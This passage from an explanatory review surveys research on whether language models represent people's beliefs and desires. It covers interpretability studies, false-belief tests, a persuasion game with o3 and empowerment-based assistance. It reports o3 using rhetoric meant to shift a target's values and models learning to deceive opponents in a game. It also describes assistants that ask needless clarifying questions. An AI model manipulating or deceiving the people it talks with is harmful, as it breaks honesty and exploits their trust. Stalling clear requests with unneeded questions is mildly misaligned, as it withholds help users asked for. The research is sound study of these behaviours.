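The same pattern affected predictions of what characters would do. Mistral-7B's accuracy on actions based on false beliefs rose from 30% to 40%, and DeepSeek-7B's rose from 48% to 57%. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) reported larger effects with a different way of computing the pattern. In the chat version of Llama-2-13B, the share of stories with both belief questions right rose from 47% to 91%, but for questions about actions it rose only from 38% to 54%. So even when a model could state what someone believed, it often failed to predict what they would do.

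### How a model finds Carla's belief

Steering shows that some pattern matters but not how the model arrives at its answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, traces the whole process. The researchers wrote CausalToM, a dataset of simple stories, and used it to study Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does, and nobody can see through the containers. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model reads the story before the question, so it can't prepare the answer in advance. Instead it attaches tags to the words, which record whether each character, object and drink came first or second. In Llama-3-70B, the process goes roughly like this:

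| Layers | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" carries a tag for the second character, and "cup" carries one for the second object. |
| 33–38 | "Coffee" carries copies of both tags, along with its own tag as the second drink. |
| by 34 | The end of the question also carries copies of the tags for Carla and the cup. |
| 34–52 | These copies have matched the ones stored at "coffee", so the end of the question now carries the tag for the second drink. |
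| 52–56 | That tag leads back to the word "coffee", which the model retrieves as its answer. |

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. The first lookback links a character and an object to a drink's tag, and the second uses that tag to fetch the drink itself.

They tested this account by swapping internal activity between pairs of stories. In the second story of one pair, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activity at the last word before the answer from this story into the first one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the copied activity already contained the drink itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The account predicts this answer because the copied activity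 contained only the tag for the first drink, and the first drink in the original story was beer. A loose association between Carla and coffee wouldn't produce this result.

The right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown" unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions. When the story does say this, the model creates another tag at the sentence about who can see whom and uses it to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob. When the researchers copied activity from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which they couldn't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

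In layers 10 to 23, the researchers needed to make the swap only at the sentence about visibility, and after layer 31, only at the question and answer. In between, they had to make it at both, as one would expect if the model was matching two copies of a tag. They are less sure what information this lookback retrieves, because it can't be determined from stories with only two characters.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses a definite procedure to work out what characters believe. However, the researchers used only stories whose questions the model already answered correctly. Most of the stories followed one template, though the researchers also found the procedure with stories from BigToM. The same procedure would be hard to identify when a model processes a long conversation in which people change their minds.

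### A belief or a record of who saw what

The procedure also looks much like the last-seen rule. It finds the state of the cup that Carla knows about, as a child might find the last place where Sally saw her marble. The tags don't mark the coffee as something Carla believes.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), by Steele, Wen and Han, examines how three models with about 7 billion parameters separate a character's belief from reality. In their stories, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. They found one small part of the models' internal activity that holds a color and another, at the question, that selects whether to answer with Anna's color or the real one. Swapping in the first part from another story changed answers about reality roughly as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so that part isn't reserved for beliefs. Swapping in the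 second made the model switch between blue and red without bringing in a color from the other story.

Some stories stated Anna's belief outright, and others only described what she had seen. A swap designed for one kind of story also worked on the other, with 74 to 97% of its usual effect in models without assistant training. The last-seen rule can't explain this, because it doesn't apply when a story only states what Anna believes. A representation shared by both kinds of story is closer to a concept of belief. A stricter test would check whether the swap also works when someone tells Anna that the cup changed color while she was away.

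Some of this machinery probably isn't specific to minds. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues asked whether models use the same internal parts to reason about mental states and to interpret ironic or indirect speech. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. In 20 models, the researchers then identified the units whose activity differed most between stories about mental states and control stories, such as one about an outdated bus schedule. They switched off these units, which made up at most 1% of the total. Accuracy fell on both kinds of task, by slightly more than when they switched off the same number of the least responsive units.

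Switching off the units didn't clearly lower performance on two tests of general language ability. But the researchers couldn't show that it harmed the understanding of speakers more than it harmed language in general, and they call their evidence suggestive. In the models they checked, switching off the same units also made the models worse at tracking where objects were. That fits the lookback account, in which a model follows Carla's belief by keeping a record of people, objects and drinks. General record-keeping can still be part of a model of mental states if the records correctly separate what each person believes from what is true.

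### Having the information and acting on it

The models in these experiments only answered questions about characters, while an assistant has to act on what it represents about its user. Two studies from 2026 found that models often have the relevant information but don't act on it.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want the model either to acknowledge the achievement or to criticize the work. The messages ended identically and differed only in an earlier sentence, which expressed either pride or a wish to hear about flaws. In all six models Kwon tested, a probe distinguished the two intentions perfectly, including in wordings it hadn't been trained on. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

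Three of the models still often gave unwanted feedback to people who wanted recognition, respecting their wish only 57 to 65% of the time. Steering these models with a pattern related to the probe raised the rate to between 85% and 98%. The other three models respected the wish 82 to 93% of the time without steering.

At the strength that worked best, Kwon's steering could make a model withhold criticism from someone who had asked for it, and a plain instruction worked about as well. The result therefore doesn't show that designers should simply strengthen such a pattern. The pattern Kwon first tried, from the layer where the probe did best, didn't improve the replies. Kwon found one that did by computing it differently and searching other layers. The layer where a probe best reads a piece of information may not be the layer where that information affects behavior.

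*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), by Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, describes assistants that ask too many questions. For example, a user asks for the draft addressed to Sam, and the assistant asks which draft the user means, even though only one fits. Of 13 families of models, the researchers studied the five that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes went ahead. When the request was clear, four of these asked about 84 to 90% of the time, and the fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4, asked 36% of the time.

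The researchers trained one probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous and another to detect whether the model was about to ask. The second was almost perfect, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from its accuracy. On one model, a classifier that used only the text of the request and facts about the available items scored 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the settings they used, the model always gave the same reply to the same text, so a probe could predict the decision without detecting its cause.

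Changing the models' internal activity gave a clearer result. In four families, the models represented the request as clear even when they were about to ask a question about it. Strengthening that representation in two of these families stopped at most one needless question out of more than 70. Changing the activity along the direction of the decision to ask stopped 72 to 100% of the questions across all five families, but this required a large change. A smaller change stopped only 12 to 20% in four families, still far more than strengthening the representation of the request had.

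When Phi-4 asked an unnecessary question, by contrast, its representation of the request was closer to that of an ambiguous one, so it may have misread the request. Training a model to recognize clear requests would help if it misreads them, but would do little if it already recognizes them and asks anyway.

The researchers also combined the two probes in one of the models. They changed the model's decision when the first probe indicated that the request was clear and the second that the model was about to ask a question. In three runs of 200 requests each, this cut mistakes from between 86 and 95 per run to between 16 and 24. The model still asked nearly all of its useful questions. Simply telling it not to ask unnecessary questions made things worse.

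### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The standards were written for the model's own beliefs about the world, so they need some changes before they can be applied to beliefs the model attributes to other people.

*Accuracy* originally means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true where we would expect the model to have the facts. For beliefs the model attributes to a person, accuracy means matching what that person believes, including when the person is wrong. Language models meet this standard reasonably well in short stories. It is harder to check with real users, because there is no story that determines what they believe.

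*Coherence* means that beliefs fit together logically and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. A person may hold contradictory beliefs, and a good model of that person should include the contradiction. But the model's account of Noor shouldn't change because of irrelevant words. Bortoletto and colleagues tested this in Llama-2 and Pythia models by putting ten random words before the statement about the story, or by adding a statement from a different story. Probes for the facts stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher, while probes for the character's belief generally became less accurate. Even specifying that the statement was about the end of the story, which should have helped, generally lowered accuracy.

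Representations were more accurate in larger models and in smaller ones with assistant training, so current models may well be more stable. But *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) found a similar weakness in a newer model, OLMo-2-13B, by testing only its answers. When asked about a character who always knows where an object is, the model gave answers that depended partly on what a different character knew. The evidence is weakest for coherence, because nobody seems to have checked whether attributed beliefs remain consistent under the kinds of negation that earlier probes failed on.

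*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works for different subjects. Zhu and colleagues' pattern carried over from questions about beliefs to questions about actions, and Steele and colleagues' results for colors also held for materials. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) decoded beliefs in models that take in both images and text, and repeated the experiment on a second dataset. This shows that the models represent beliefs in both datasets, but not that they represent them in the same way. Nearly all of this work is about where objects are or what state they are in, so a probe that can read what Noor believes about milk may be useless for reading what a patient believes about a treatment.

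*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as one would expect of a belief. The evidence for use is the strongest, because swaps change answers about characters in ways that researchers predicted in advance. It is weaker for predictions of what people will do, and the assistants that asked needless questions show that using information to answer a question is different from using it to help. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is hard to test without knowing what the model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would act on them differently. Similarly, an assistant could use its beliefs about a user to explain a mistake or to take advantage of it.

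These standards are stricter than Dennett's, under which reliable prediction might be enough. Large language models contain at least part of an implicit model of what people believe, even by these standards. It works in simple stories, but it can change with irrelevant wording and doesn't reliably guide what the language models do.

### What people want

Much less is known about desires. In BigToM, the text states what the character wants, such as Noor wanting to make a cappuccino, so a model only has to retrieve it. Zhu and colleagues found that their belief patterns responded strongly to the words describing these desires, but that doesn't show that the model represents desires separately. Tsvilodub and colleagues included some stories with questions about what a person wants, but combined them with stories about false beliefs before choosing which units to switch off.

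Kwon's study comes closest. In some messages, the sender didn't say what they wanted. One mentioned that the object was a birthday present, and another that it was going into a portfolio. Probes distinguished these intentions 87 to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that counted words. But a wish for the next reply to praise a birdhouse is very different from what someone would want for their life after thinking it over.

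A fuller test would check whether beliefs and desires combine in the right way. Suppose Noor wants oat milk and believes that a pitcher contains it, but it actually contains almond milk. Researchers could swap in a desire for almond milk and leave her belief alone. The model should then predict that she will look for another pitcher. If they also swapped in the belief that this pitcher contains almond milk, the model should predict that she will use it. None of the studies above has done this, so there is little evidence that language models represent how beliefs and desires together produce actions.

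Even if that test succeeded, reading the desires of real users would be harder than reading those of characters. A probe needs labels to train on, and a story's writer can decide what Noor wants. For a real person, researchers would have to base the labels on what the person chose or said. As with Leo and his potato chips, that doesn't establish what the person wants.

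## Testing GPT-4o and o3 for a causal model of other minds

Researchers outside OpenAI can't probe or steer GPT-4o and o3, because the company hasn't released the models' internal workings. They have to judge from the models' answers and actions whether they represent how beliefs and desires produce behavior. Scientists who study apes have long faced a similar problem. Their best solution was to put the animal in a situation so new that it couldn't rely on what it knew about how others behave.

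### Reading minds and reading behavior

In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room while a researcher put food in one of two cups. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often if its rival hadn't seen where it was. This looks like reasoning about what the rival knows, but Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that the chimpanzee would only need the behavioral rule that a rival who was facing the food when it went into the cup will probably go after it. Another version, in which the researchers sent in a different dominant chimpanzee that hadn't watched, didn't rule out this explanation, because the low-ranking one could still go by which rival had been facing the food.

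Povinelli and Vonk thought that more controls of this kind would never settle whether animals have an idea of seeing or knowing. An animal can infer what another sees or knows only from the other's behavior, so it must already recognize that behavior. Recognizing the behavior is enough to predict what usually comes next, whether or not the animal also has such an idea.

One proposed test, adapted from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, uses two buckets. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and cannot see, then puts on a blue one and can. Later she can beg from either of two people, one wearing the red bucket and the other the blue. She has never watched anyone else in a bucket, so she has no behavior to generalize from. If she begs from the person in the blue one, she must be using her own experience to work out who can see her. Researchers now call this the *goggles test*.

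In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues reported a version with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Each ape first watched an experimenter move food and other objects behind a fabric barrier. The barrier was see-through at close range for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two kinds looked the same from a distance. All the apes later saw the same video. In it, an actor watches an ape-like character put an object in one of two boxes. The actor then goes behind the barrier, and the character moves the object to the other box before leaving with it. The actor comes back and reaches out between the boxes, while an eye tracker records where the ape watching the video is looking.

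Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object. Apes that had seen through it favored neither box, as expected if they thought the actor knew the object was gone. The evidence is modest, because the difference in looking time comes from 30 apes (p = 0.033) and the groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first. An ape might also have learned only that this barrier hides things, treated the actor behind it as absent, and applied the last-seen rule. Even then, it would have had to apply what it learned about its own view to the actor's.

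New situations matter even more in tests of language models, which may simply recognize a story like Sally's.

### One problem in two stories

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with one another. If GPT-4o had a causal model of minds, its predictions of actions should agree with its inferences about beliefs and desires, and both should stay the same when a story's details change but its logic doesn't.

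The first story resembles the kitchen example that illustrated Bayes' rule. Jason is standing next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside them, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes either both fruits or only one. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

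A rational Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing but the fruit he dislikes and the basket has something better. This is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a predictor that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, and its answers agreed more closely with a full model of rational choice than with any version that left out beliefs, desires or the effort of walking.

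The second story takes place at a film festival in a country whose language the character doesn't speak. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. Action and romance films replace the apples and oranges of the first story, and waiting replaces walking. Every situation in one story has an exact counterpart in the other. If GPT-4o had a single abstract model of how people choose, its answers to the two stories should have a correlation close to 1.

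| What GPT-4o had to work out | What it had to go on | Correlation between the two stories |
|---|---|---|
| what the character will do | his beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| what he believes | his action and desires | 0.78 |
| what he wants | his action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| what he believes and wants | his action alone | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. Those about desires did worst, which is a problem for an assistant that has to work out what its user wants.

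Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences agreed within each story. They used Bayes' rule to calculate which beliefs and desires its predictions implied, then compared these with the ones it had inferred directly. GPT-4o might not reason by Bayes' rule, so they also used a more lenient check. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he likes only apples and thinks the box is full of them. To pass, GPT-4o must predict that someone with that belief and desire will walk to the basket. If it predicts the box instead, the belief and desire it inferred don't explain what Jason did. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both stories.

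The lenient check shows only that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences often disagree, so the researchers' conclusion that they are unrelated is too strong. The two stories may also be less alike than their logic suggests, because a reasonable person might mind an 85-minute wait much more than a short walk. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rule-based models of human reasoning, not with people's own answers to both stories, so we don't know how close to 1 people would come. But a difference between waiting and walking wouldn't explain why GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other within a single story.

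### A persuasion game

Jason never reacts to anything GPT-4o does, but Moore and colleagues gave o3, a 2025 model that reasons in writing before it answers, a task in which it had to change someone's mind. o3 plays a persuader who wants a target to choose proposal A out of three. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, how fast companies develop them, and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine, while the target is missing four.

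Moore and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the persuader fails if it reveals either nothing or everything. For example, a target that likes safety, speed and trust equally gives a proposal one point for each of them the proposal increases and subtracts one for each it decreases, ignoring any effects the target doesn't know about.

| What the target learns | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | What it chooses |
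|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed, and C decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| the same two facts, and that B increases both speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore has to reveal two of the missing facts and keep quiet about the other two. Someone who reveals n facts at random, possibly with repeats, succeeds with probability

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

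The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both helpful facts then come up. The result is highest when n is 6, at only 7.5%.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its values and what it had learned. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half the games, and had to ask in the other half. The experiment compared 200 games played by o3 in each condition with about 400 games played by 124 people.

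In two further experiments, people took the program's place. In the first, they played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choices that fit those values. In the second, they used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows the share of games in which the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, had to ask | People, had to ask | o3, could see | People, could see |
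|---|---|---|---|---|
| program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| people with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| people with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to ask questions. It asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). Revealing two facts was enough to win, and revealing the wrong ones lost the game. Moore and colleagues infer that people use a causal model of the target's mind, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves.

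The researchers acknowledge that o3 may instead be bad at planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what it has learned. An uncooperative program may also have confused a model that learned from ordinary conversation. The results fit these explanations at least as well. When o3 could see what the target knew and wanted, it chose the right facts about three times as often as people did. It may have done this by matching facts to preferences, but that already uses the target's beliefs and desires to predict a choice. It couldn't ask the right questions first and wait for the answers. People also failed in 78% of the games in which they could see everything, and since we wouldn't conclude from this that people don't understand minds, we should be cautious about concluding it from o3's failures.

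### Influence without understanding

When the targets were people, o3 no longer had much trouble in games where it had to ask what the target knew and wanted. In the role-playing experiment, it persuaded 51% of them, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders persuaded 34%, but the samples were small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.103). The advantage of o3 over human persuaders was clearer when both could see this information without asking.

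Moore and colleagues also calculated how the program would have responded to the same messages. In the role-playing games where the persuader had to ask, it would have agreed only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. People were easier to persuade because they volunteered what they knew and wanted. They could also do the persuader a favor when two proposals seemed equally good, whereas the program kept its original choice. Finally, they could respond to rhetoric. In one game with people's own values, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, an argument aimed at changing what the target cares about rather than adding a fact.

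The role-players almost never chose a worse proposal than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so they weren't simply making mistakes. Successful persuasion in this experiment therefore often left the target better off.

The researchers excluded many games. In the role-playing experiment they collected 413 and kept 184, dropping 47 that the players hadn't finished and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. In the last experiment they kept only 146 of 422, mostly because people's first choices didn't fit the values estimated from the survey. Either those people had misunderstood the task or the survey estimates were wrong. The 94% score for o3 comes from just 18 games. Its lead over people in that condition holds up when the researchers relax the exclusions, but the gap between its own scores of 43% and 94% is no longer statistically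 significant.

Even so, o3 persuaded many people with a strategy that hardly ever worked on a target that only the right facts could persuade. A system can therefore influence people without a good model of their minds. Leaving such models out of AI would not be enough to prevent manipulation, though some researchers fear that including them makes it more likely. But if the gap between 43% and 94% is real, knowing what people believe and want makes a persuasive system considerably more effective.

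Newer systems are also persuasive outside such games. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is much stronger evidence than 18 games with o3 that AI can influence people, but it is weak evidence that AI understands them, because a debater or fundraiser can succeed with familiar arguments and plenty of facts.

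### Altered false-belief stories

GPT-4o and o3 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer models do better on many tests of this kind. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that an early GPT model could pass standard false-belief stories but failed after small changes that should have altered the answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with the same kinds of changes, so that the models couldn't have memorized them. The test had 14 questions, each worth up to one point.

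| Model | Ten questions with other changes | Two about a see-through container | Two about an object on top of something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with written reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without written reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "Nike shoes" himself. Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model find an answer it could already reach, and doesn't give it a new ability.

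The last two columns are harder to explain this way. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain sight, so he should see where it is. In its reasoning, Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task, and it answered that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the room to get this right, but Claude's answer is also what the last-seen rule predicts. A model that represents how seeing changes belief should update Adu's belief when he walks in. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just two questions of each kind and Adu might not glance around first.

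Earlier benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce strengthen the clue. With its reasoning effort set to high, OpenAI's o3-mini answered correctly for 99.5% of characters with false beliefs but only 28.5% of characters with true ones. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. So o3-mini apparently predicted false beliefs whether or not the characters had missed anything. It would have looked almost perfect on a test that included only false beliefs. On another benchmark, a high-effort version of o1 correctly answered 95% of questions about a character's beliefs and 59% of those about the character's goals, which fits GPT-4o's difficulty with desires.

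Small open models are further behind. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of them on 192 short passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is either present or away. The models had to complete a sentence such as "John looks for the book in the". Only 14 models gave completions that reliably depended on whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average across models was 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. The study left out the leading commercial models, so it provides little evidence of what they can do.

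It also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the object's old location if the sentence began with "John thinks" instead of "John looks", perhaps because we often say that someone thinks something when it isn't true. This wording affected people about as much as it affected the typical model, but what John had seen affected people much more than it affected any model. A model can therefore seem to attribute a false belief partly because the sentence contains the word "thinks".

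### Acting on what others know

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models, including the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, in a game where they had to act on their inferences about what each player knew. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. Suppose the teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. An opponent then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The teammate will have to name what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns a point. The model loses half a point if it gives or requests information, but it can pass without losing anything. It should tell the teammate about the ball in this case, but pass if the teammate saw the switch.

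Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without written reasoning. The most recent models matched people at judging what others knew. These models became less accurate when someone's knowledge changed more times, while adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect. This suggests they were tracking what each player knew, which fits the internal evidence of belief tracking.

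Yet answering questions was easier than acting. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, correctly stated a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. In a related comparison, models that had to act on whether a teammate's belief was true or false chose correctly 64% of the time. This rose to 97% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. The models' usual mistake was telling people things they didn't need to know. The best models were nearly perfect when they could reason in writing.

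Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance when it had to account for its own ignorance. For example, if the model's character leaves the room while others stay behind, the contents of the bag may change, so the model should ask its teammate before answering. Some recent models matched people when they could reason in writing, though the comparison group was only ten people recruited through online groups for AI alignment. An assistant with this weakness could accurately track what its user knows and still fail to ask whether the user's plans had changed since they last spoke.

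Written reasoning also made the models better at deceiving opponents. The best strategy was to give up half a point to mislead an opponent who believed the truth, and to say nothing to one who was already wrong. Models that could reason in writing followed this strategy much more often. This result comes closer than the persuasion experiments to showing that a model can influence someone through that person's beliefs, though Ackerman can't rule out that the models were imitating deception in their training data. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors.

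Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested people and language models against opponents that adapt. In one game, the player is an employee who can work or shirk, while a computer-controlled employer decides whether to inspect. The employer takes into account what the employee expects it to do. GPT-5 did about as well as people over 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37 points per round on its own, but 0.56 when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing. People averaged 0.55. Much of GPT-4.1's weakness therefore came from not predicting the employer's move unless asked, even though it was able to.

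The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of program. The simplest did not model the player. The next predicted the player's moves, and the most sophisticated also accounted for the player predicting the program's moves. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The mathematical model that best described GPT-5's choices represents several layers of reasoning about what an opponent expects the player to do.

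Whether or not GPT-5 reasons in this way, it clearly adjusted to how its opponents chose, which would be hard to explain with a memorized story about Sally. But the opponents in rock-paper-scissors and the players in Ackerman's game all wanted to win, so neither test required a model to infer what somebody wanted.

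## Helping people without modeling what they want

GPT-4o inferred people's desires less consistently than the other parts of their minds, and even complete knowledge of someone's behavior isn't enough to establish what they want. Some researchers have therefore tried to build assistants that help people without inferring their wants. Most of this work uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. An assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment needs some account of what people can do or how they usually act, but it has no variable for the person's goal. A more radical proposal is to keep models of people out of AI systems entirely.

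### Counting what a person can bring about

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about the future state of the world:

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of [H(future state) − H(future state | actions)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the future is before we know what the person will do, and the second is how uncertain it still is once we know. An elevator that stops at a random floor whatever button you press gives you no empowerment, even though you could end up on any floor. If every action has a definite result, the second term is zero, and empowerment is log2 of the number of states the person can reach.

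Suppose Ines is in a corridor six cells long, with a heavy box in the fourth cell. She can reach three cells, so her empowerment is log2 3, or 1.58 bits. If a robot lifts the box out of the corridor, she can reach all six, and her empowerment rises to 2.58 bits. The robot has doubled her options without knowing which cell she wanted to reach. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply here, because the robot does not try to infer a reward function.

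*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with inferring the person's goal. In its grid, four blocks surround a simulated person who heads straight for a goal. The robot can move the blocks but can't see the goal. In the goal-inference versions, the robot starts with a list of possible goals and updates the probability of each one as the person moves.

| What the robot does | How often the person reaches the goal | Average steps when they do |
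|---|---|---|
| infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When the goal-inferring robot was mistaken or unsure, it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so both were stuck. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would have moved the block because the block limited where the person could go. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference works best when the list of candidate goals is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods.

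They also tested empowerment with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. One copilot was rewarded for successful landings. Another got the same reward plus a small bonus when random moves from its current state would lead to widely varying positions, a quick substitute for calculating empowerment. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second, which had learned to keep the spacecraft steady.

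When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing. Even the successful version assumed that players wanted to land, because its main reward was for landing.

### Measuring the effect of what people actually do

Klyubin's measure counts everything a person could do, including things they never would. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use *effective empowerment*, the information that someone's actions carry about the future given how they actually behave. Their assistant learns to estimate how likely each future state is, both with and without knowing the person's latest action. Its reward is

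log [P(future state | situation, person's action) / P(future state | situation)]

The reward is log 2 if the action made the state that followed twice as likely, and 0 if it made no difference. A person who always makes the same choice therefore has no effective empowerment, however many other choices they have.

The paper also proves a link between this measure and what people want:

person's average reward ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

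Here β is the consistency parameter in the exponential rule that the person is assumed to follow, and e is about 2.72. The person must also be able to reach every state eventually, and the measure must cover a long enough period ahead. The average is over all the wants a person might have, spread evenly across the possible states of the world. A high score therefore guarantees some average benefit across an imaginary population, but it doesn't guarantee that Ines benefits. The even spread is also an assumption about wants, and it is unrealistic because people care about very few of the differences between possible states.

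The new method learned more slowly than the old one when Du and colleagues' grid had two blocks. With five or more blocks, the new method did much better, while the old method did worse than a robot that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tried both methods in the cooking game Overcooked, where the partner was a program trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward function | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
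|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment beat random moves in all three kitchens, so it helped. But its lead over reward inference is weak evidence of how well inference can work, because this version of inference was no better than random in two kitchens and far worse in the third. In one kitchen, the empowerment agent waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added its own, even though another pot was nearly full. Following a partner's lead like this may suit some people and annoy others, but the study included no human players.

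### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Language-model assistants usually learn from users' approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with such assistants have the potential to disempower people, and warned that training for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' empowerment in the long run. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried an alternative for coding assistants, which often start with a useful suggestion and then carry on into code the programmer didn't want. They reasoned that when a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little control over the result, so the assistant may as well write them, but that it should stop where the programmer could plausibly write several different things.

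To find these points, a language model estimates how likely each piece of text in existing programs is, given what came before. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.92 and then 0.46. If the threshold is 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. This training requires no ratings, and the language model that estimates the probabilities isn't given the problem that the program is meant to solve.

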